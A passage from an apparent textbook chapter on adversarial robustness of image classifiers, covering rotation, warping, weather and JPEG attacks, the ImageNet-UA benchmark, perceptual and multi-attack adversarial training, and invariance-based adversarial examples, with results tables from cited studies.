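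Hou and Liu's remedy is a threat-conditional network, which takes the radius as an input along with the image. A small added module uses the radius to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and they train the network on radii drawn at random from the five. The ResNet-18 version has 4.6% more parameters than a single ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it beat the best specialist at every radius except zero, where it scored 93.9% and the specialist scored 95.1%.

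The method needs a radius as input, which a defender rarely knows when an image arrives, but Hou and Liu report that accuracy holds up when the supplied radius is wrong. The results are less consistent on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger threat-conditional network had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained only at that radius.

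## Attacks that move, recolour or distort the image

Training on several norms at once still covers only small changes to pixel values. Moving a picture by one pixel, tilting it or darkening it can change thousands of values by large amounts, yet a person still recognises the picture. Such changes lie far outside a norm ball of the usual radius. Norm training sometimes helps against them, but it often has no effect and in a few cases does harm.

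### A shift of one pixel

Suppose a grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels has columns that alternate between black (0) and white (1), and the pattern continues beyond the frame. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black, but a person still sees the same stripes. All 1,024 values change by 1, so the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of √1,024 = 32 and an ℓ1 norm of 1,024. These are the largest values the three norms can take for this image, because no pixel can change by more than 1.

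The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 1/32 of this change. If the stripes were stored as a colour picture with 3,072 values, the change would have an ℓ1 norm of 3,072, 256 times the usual ℓ1 radius of 12.

The size of the perturbation depends as much on the image as on the shift. If the stripes are one pixel wide, a two-pixel shift changes nothing because the pattern repeats. If they are eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes only four columns, and the ℓ1 norm falls to 128 while the ℓ∞ norm stays at 1. Photographs are smoother than one-pixel stripes, but most contain sharp edges, and a small shift changes pixels along those edges by far more than 8/255.

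Recolouring has a similar effect. Darkening a picture by 20% lowers a value of 0.8 to 0.64, a change of 0.16, which is five times the usual ℓ∞ radius. If the picture's 3,072 values average 0.5, the ℓ1 norm of the change is about 307, or 26 times the usual ℓ1 radius.

### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attacker who may only turn and move the picture. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

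(u·cos θ − v·sin θ + a, u·sin θ + v·cos θ + b)

where θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts. A rotation of 30° moves a pixel ten places to the right of the centre to (8.66, 5). Few pixels land exactly on the grid, so the attacker computes the new image by interpolating between neighbouring values.

The perturbation set contains all rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues searched this set in three ways. In the gradient search, they started from random parameters and took 200 steps of PGD on θ, a and b. In the grid search, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction. In the third search, worst-of-10, they drew ten random transformations and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary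 networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy less than a single random transformation did, and on ImageNet they lowered it by only 0.3 points more. Trying ten random transformations lowered accuracy much more than either method, and it requires access only to the network's outputs.

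This is the opposite of the result for the ℓ∞ ball, where Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached peaks of similar height from almost any start. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. They suggest that the low peaks are a serious obstacle because there are so few parameters. A search over three parameters has fewer ways to keep climbing than a search over thousands of pixels.

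The small number of parameters also makes exhaustive search possible. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most harmful rotations and translations, and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations reduced accuracy only slightly further. A tester can therefore come close to the true inner maximum for this perturbation set, which nobody can do for an ℓ∞ ball.

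Some of the drop in accuracy could have come from parts of the picture leaving the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### ℓ∞ training against spatial attacks

The same experiments included networks trained with PGD in the ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 6.0%, which is hardly any protection. On MNIST it lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

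On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network more vulnerable to translations but not to rotations. With rotations alone, the ℓ∞-trained network, which withstood changes of 0.3 to every pixel, scored 72.0% and the ordinary network 71.0%. With translations alone, in which an attacker moved the digits by up to three pixels, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 34.1% and the ordinary network 89.8%.

When an attacker added ℓ∞ perturbations to rotated and shifted images, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops each attack caused alone. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent.

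A developer who expects rotations and translations can train on them. Adding random transformations to the training images raised grid-search accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues raised it further, to 97.3%, 69.2% and 52.8%, by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. This made training about six times slower, but a full grid search for every training image would have taken hundreds of times as long. On unaltered images, the ImageNet network trained this way was as accurate as the ordinary one, and the CIFAR-10 network was 1.3 points less accurate.

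They then had the trained networks classify several randomly transformed copies of each test image and take a majority vote. This raised the scores to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The min-max method therefore also works outside norm balls. However, these networks trained on rotations and shifts up to a stated limit, and the objective doesn't cover warping or fog.

### Smooth warping

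Xiao and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that moves each pixel separately but requires neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways. It chooses the movements that best cause a misclassification. Unlike a random rotation, it needs the gradient of the network or of a substitute.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, built a version for larger pictures, which they call the elastic attack. It works as follows:

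1. Assign every pixel a displacement of at most ε in each direction.
2. Smooth these displacements by averaging them over nearby pixels with a Gaussian filter, so that neighbours move together.
3. Set each pixel of the new image to the value found at the displaced position in the old one, interpolating where necessary.
4. Adjust the displacements by PGD to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

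On the one-pixel stripes, a displacement of 1 pixel everywhere gives the shifted image. A displacement of 0.5 pixels everywhere gives uniform grey, because every new pixel is the average of a black and a white neighbour. A small, smooth movement can therefore erase an image made entirely of fine detail.

To warp an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker chooses about 100,000 numbers, which is too many for grid search. Kang and colleagues trained with 30 steps of this attack, compared with ten for the other attacks, and were still not confident that it had found the worst warp.

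### Which kinds of robustness transfer

The elastic attack was one of five types in their study, along with ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and JPEG. JPEG files store small patches of an image as sums of wave patterns, and in the JPEG attack the attacker may change the strength of each pattern by at most ε. The perturbation set is again an ℓ∞ ball, but over wave strengths instead of pixel values.

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, against each type of attack at a range of radii. They then tested every network against 32 attacks, with six or seven radii for each type. Each attack aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

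Training against the elastic attack at a radius of at least 4 generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size but lowered it against all other types. ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against all other attacks.

Conclusions like these depend on choosing radii fairly. Kang and colleagues showed that by deliberately choosing biased radii from their own results, they could make the ℓ1 and elastic attacks seem stronger than they were. They recommend a range that starts where adversarial training reduces accuracy almost not at all and ends where the attack either confuses people or substantially reduces the accuracy of networks trained against it. They also drew only conclusions that do not depend on exactly how an attack's strength grows with its radius.

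### The benchmark of unforeseen attacks

An attacker can pick a method that the developer has never seen. Online advertisers, for example, have altered the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on earlier ads. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for this situation. It allows developers to train against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, then tests the model with six other attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of striped blotches.

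The weather attacks differ from ordinary bad weather because the attacker optimises the snow or fog. Randomly generated snow and fog had little effect on the networks, but light snow with carefully chosen flakes caused more errors than heavy random snow.

To put attacks of different strength on one scale, the benchmark divides a network's accuracy by what specialised training can achieve. For each attack,

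score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on this attack achieved)

For the ℓ∞ attack, the best accuracy fell from 84.6% at a radius of 1/255 to 12.9% at 32/255, and the best accuracies at all six radii add up to 362.8. An ordinary network scored 7.3, so its accuracies added up to about 26, an average of 4.4%. The table gives the ℓ∞ score and the average score over the six unforeseen attacks. The ℓ2 radius of 2,400 is in brightness steps and equals 9.4 on the scale from 0 to 1.

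| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ (8/255) and ℓ2 (2,400) | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Norm training helped even against attacks that look nothing like norm perturbations. ℓ2 training substantially improved the score against every attack except fog. But raising the ℓ∞ training radius from 4/255 to 32/255 lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by more than ten points, while the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose by 16. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen networks that were less robust to the others.

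Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and added almost nothing. Specialised networks scored above 80 against each attack, often above 90, so a score of about 50 is far below theirs. AugMix, which combines simple random alterations of the training images, provides part of the benefit without adversarial training. It raised the unforeseen score of one ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

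### The enlarged benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in a revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, extended the collection to 19 attacks outside the pixel norms and chose eight for the main score. The eight are JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor noise, plus wood (rings like those in a plank), glitch (horizontal bars with displaced colours), kaleidoscope (coloured polygons over the picture) and pixel (uneven pixelation).

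Every attack has the form A(x, δ), where δ contains the settings of the distortion, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The attacker runs PGD on δ within a norm ball. The norm and radius therefore limit the settings rather than the pixels, and a small change in δ can change many pixels by a large amount.

The revised score is plain accuracy averaged over the eight attacks at medium strength, so it cannot be compared with the earlier score. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet.

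| Attack | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained (8/255) | ℓ2-trained (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

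Both kinds of norm training helped against wood, glitch and snow, but did practically nothing against kaleidoscope and Gabor noise, which cover parts of the picture. The large advantage of ℓ2 training comes almost entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the two networks average 10.4% and 10.2%, so the recommendation to prefer ℓ2 training depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes.

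Better networks without any adversarial training can match these gains. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and averaged 19.2% on the eight unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained mostly on unlabelled images, had 15.3% under ℓ∞ attacks and the highest average in the comparison, 27.7%. An ℓ∞-trained transformer had 57.1% under ℓ∞ attacks and averaged nearly as much as DINOv2, 25.8%. DINOv2 was more accurate on kaleidoscope (46.2% against 8.1%) but less accurate on JPEG (14.3% against 52.6%). These networks differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it shows that ℓ∞ accuracy poorly predicts accuracy against other distortions.

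### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

One reply to these results is to keep worst-case training and change the measure of distance. In perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2020, the distance between two images is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) lists the activations of a neural network's internal units when it receives image x. Early layers of such networks respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger shapes. If φ recorded only the number, width and direction of the edges, the shifted stripes would be at distance zero from the original and a uniform grey image would be far away. Real networks only approximate this behaviour.

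The search is harder with such a distance. PGD's projection step has a simple formula for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, but Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that most other distances have none. They instead use a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which works with almost any distance that has a gradient. The solver also reports how far a result violates the limit and how close it is to a true peak, so a tester can tell whether the search ended too early.

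Perceptual training still assumes a perturbation set, which contains all images within a chosen perceptual radius. This set covers more kinds of change than a norm ball, but its boundary depends on φ. It includes visibly different images where φ is not sensitive enough to a change, and leaves out harmless ones where φ is too sensitive.

### Penalising changes in the features

Dai and colleagues, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), keep an ordinary training set of perturbations and add a penalty. A classifier first turns the image into a list of features h(x) and then chooses a label from them. The penalty is the largest difference between the features of any two permitted versions of the same image:

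max over δ₁, δ₂ ∈ S of ‖h(x + δ₁) − h(x + δ₂)‖

Ordinary adversarial training only requires the predicted label to stay correct, so the features may still move a long way as the input varies within S, without crossing a decision boundary. An attack from a slightly larger set can then push them across. Keeping the features close together leaves a larger margin before they cross.

The method assumes that a network whose features are stable inside S will also be fairly stable outside it. This is plausible for a somewhat larger ball of the same norm, but less so for a shift or a kaleidoscope pattern, because S contains nothing like them.

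### Learning the perturbation set from data

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes model-based training, in which a second network produces the altered images. Developers often have examples of a change, such as traffic signs photographed in clear weather and in snow, but no formula for it. They train a generator G(x, δ) that takes an image and a short list of settings and returns the same scene with more or less snow. The objective becomes

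min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ ∈ Δ of J(θ, G(xᵢ, δ), yᵢ)

where Δ is the permitted range of settings. The outer minimisation is the same as before, and the inner maximisation now looks for the most confusing snowfall that G can draw.

Here the perturbation set consists of everything the generator G can produce. A generator that has learned to add snow does not produce fog or rotations, and if its snow is unrealistic, the classifier trains on the wrong images. However, the developer can reuse a generator, and some of Robey's experiments apply generators to datasets they were not trained on.

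### Training on a long list of attacks

If a developer can name the likely attacks, the most direct method is to train on all of them. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 attacks: the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, one perceptual attack and 17 distortions, including snow, fog, blur, elastic warping and changes of hue.

They first measured how the attacks interfere with each other. Starting from an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, they trained on one attack after another for three epochs each and recorded the change in accuracy under every attack. Training on norm perturbations raised accuracy against most distortions, but training on most distortions lowered accuracy against norm perturbations. Over all pairs of attacks, the losses in accuracy outweighed the gains.

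A second-order approximation gives a reason. Let R be the average worst-case loss over two attacks, and suppose that training on one of them moves the network's parameters by a distance D. The change in R is then at most about

−‖∇R‖·D·cos ψ + ½λD²

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient for the attack in use, and λ is the largest curvature of R. This is negative, and so the average improves, as long as D is below 2‖∇R‖·cos ψ/λ. With a gradient norm of 1, a cosine of 0.5 and a curvature of 10, the limit is 0.1. Long training on a single attack exceeds it, and attacks whose gradients point in different directions lower it.

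Running all 21 attacks on every image avoids this problem but takes about 20 times as long as running one. Wang and colleagues therefore use one attack per batch and choose it by a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing what they pay. Each attack gets the score

exp(αR) + √(2·log N / n)

In this formula, the reward R measures how much recent training on the attack lowered the loss on that attack and on the others. N is the number of batches so far, n is the number that used this attack, and α is a constant, usually 10. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times a weight for its importance.

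For example, after 1,000 batches, an attack with a reward of 0.05 and 40 uses has a score of 1.65 + 0.59 = 2.24. An attack with no reward and ten uses has a score of 1 + 1.18 = 2.18, so the rule chooses it almost as often. This stops the network from forgetting attacks that currently have low rewards.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The times are averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The overall figure gives equal weight to the three norms as a group and to the 18 other attacks as a group.

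| Choice of attack | Clean | Three norms | 18 other attacks | Overall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% | 33.5% | – |
| At random | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 51.4% | 2,387 |
| Bandit rule | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 51.8% | 2,408 |
| All 21 for every batch (PCGrad) | 84.4% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 47,824 |

Fine-tuning raised overall accuracy by 18 points. Almost all of this gain came from the list of attacks, because choosing attacks from it at random scored only 0.4 points below the bandit rule, a difference of about one standard deviation over five runs. The rule's clearest advantage is its speed compared with PCGrad, which computes the update for every attack and removes the parts that conflict. The bandit rule came within 0.3 points of PCGrad's accuracy in a twentieth of the time.

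The perturbation set is the union of the 21 attacks at chosen strengths. Wang and colleagues used the same 21 for training and testing, so the results do not show how well the protection extends to other attacks. They also report averages, so an attacker who can pick the most damaging distortion for each image would succeed more often than the table suggests. In a further experiment, they added the distortions to training in six groups. Average accuracy over all the attacks rose steadily, while accuracy against norm-bounded attacks fell slightly. Adding edge, fog and texture distortions lowered accuracy in two of the other groups.

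### Why a larger norm ball is no substitute

Raising the radius until the ball contains shifts and rotations fails because a ball that large can also contain a blank image. Replacing every pixel of the striped image with mid-grey changes each value by 0.5, which gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5, an ℓ2 norm of 16 and an ℓ1 norm of 512. Each is exactly half the corresponding norm for the shifted stripes, so any ball around the original that contains the harmless shift also contains the blank image. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

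Engstrom and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in general terms. Two images look alike if they are close enough in a norm, but they can also look alike when they are far apart. Small norm balls rely only on the first fact, so they are useful even though they model perception poorly. At larger radii, images in the same ball can look different.

### Perturbations that change the true label

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for a classifier to fail. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the familiar kind, the picture still shows the same thing but the classifier changes its answer. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change turns the picture into something else but the classifier keeps its old answer.

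Suppose a handwritten 4 has an open top that eight white pixels would close. Adding those pixels turns the 4 into a 9, and the change has an ℓ1 norm of about 8, less than the radius of 10 that researchers have used for MNIST. A network trained to label every image within that radius of the original as a 4 has therefore been trained to label this 9 as a 4.

Worst-case training causes this error because the objective gives every perturbed image its original label. That label is correct only if no perturbation in the set changes what the picture shows. If one does, the classifier's loss for the old label is high there, so a perfect inner search will find it and the training step will teach the classifier the wrong label.

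The two kinds of robustness conflict. Let r be the share of test images for which a classifier gives the original label everywhere in the ball, and q the share for which the ball contains an image that people would label differently. At least r + q − 1 of the images belong to both groups. With r = 90% and q = 30%, that is 20%. The classifier counts as robust on each of these images but mislabels the altered version. For a fixed ball, once r exceeds 1 − q, raising it further increases the guaranteed minimum share of such errors.

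Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on leading models, some trained adversarially and some with proofs of robustness. They made small perturbations that changed the image's class according to human labellers but left the models' answers unchanged, in some cases provably. A proof of robustness gives no protection here, because it guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. The researchers report that defences against sensitivity-based attacks reduce accuracy on invariance-based attacks such as these.

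One explanation is that standard datasets contain features that predict the label and are too robust. If every ship in a dataset appears on open water and no other object does, a classifier that uses only the water will label every test image correctly, however the ship's outline is changed. It will also label an image "ship" after someone has painted the ship out. Its clean and robust accuracy don't reveal this fault, because ships and water also appear together in the test images.

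The limit applies to every perturbation set, including those that model perception better than a norm does. A 6 is still readable when rotated by 30°, but becomes a 9 at 180°. A change of hue that is harmless on a car can change the meaning of a traffic light. Attack designers therefore have to check their perturbation sets with people. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to confirm that the medium distortions in their benchmark leave the images recognisable. The first version of the benchmark, by Kang and colleagues, allowed distortions large enough to confuse people, so errors on the largest distortions are weaker evidence of a fault in the classifier.

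The distance at which the label changes also differs from image to image. Turning a 4 into a 9 by closing its top may take eight pixels in one image and twenty in another, while turning a 0 into a 1 means erasing most of the digit. Training with a single radius for all images forces the model to give wrong answers on altered versions of the images closest to another class, and it leaves out larger changes to other images that don't change their label.
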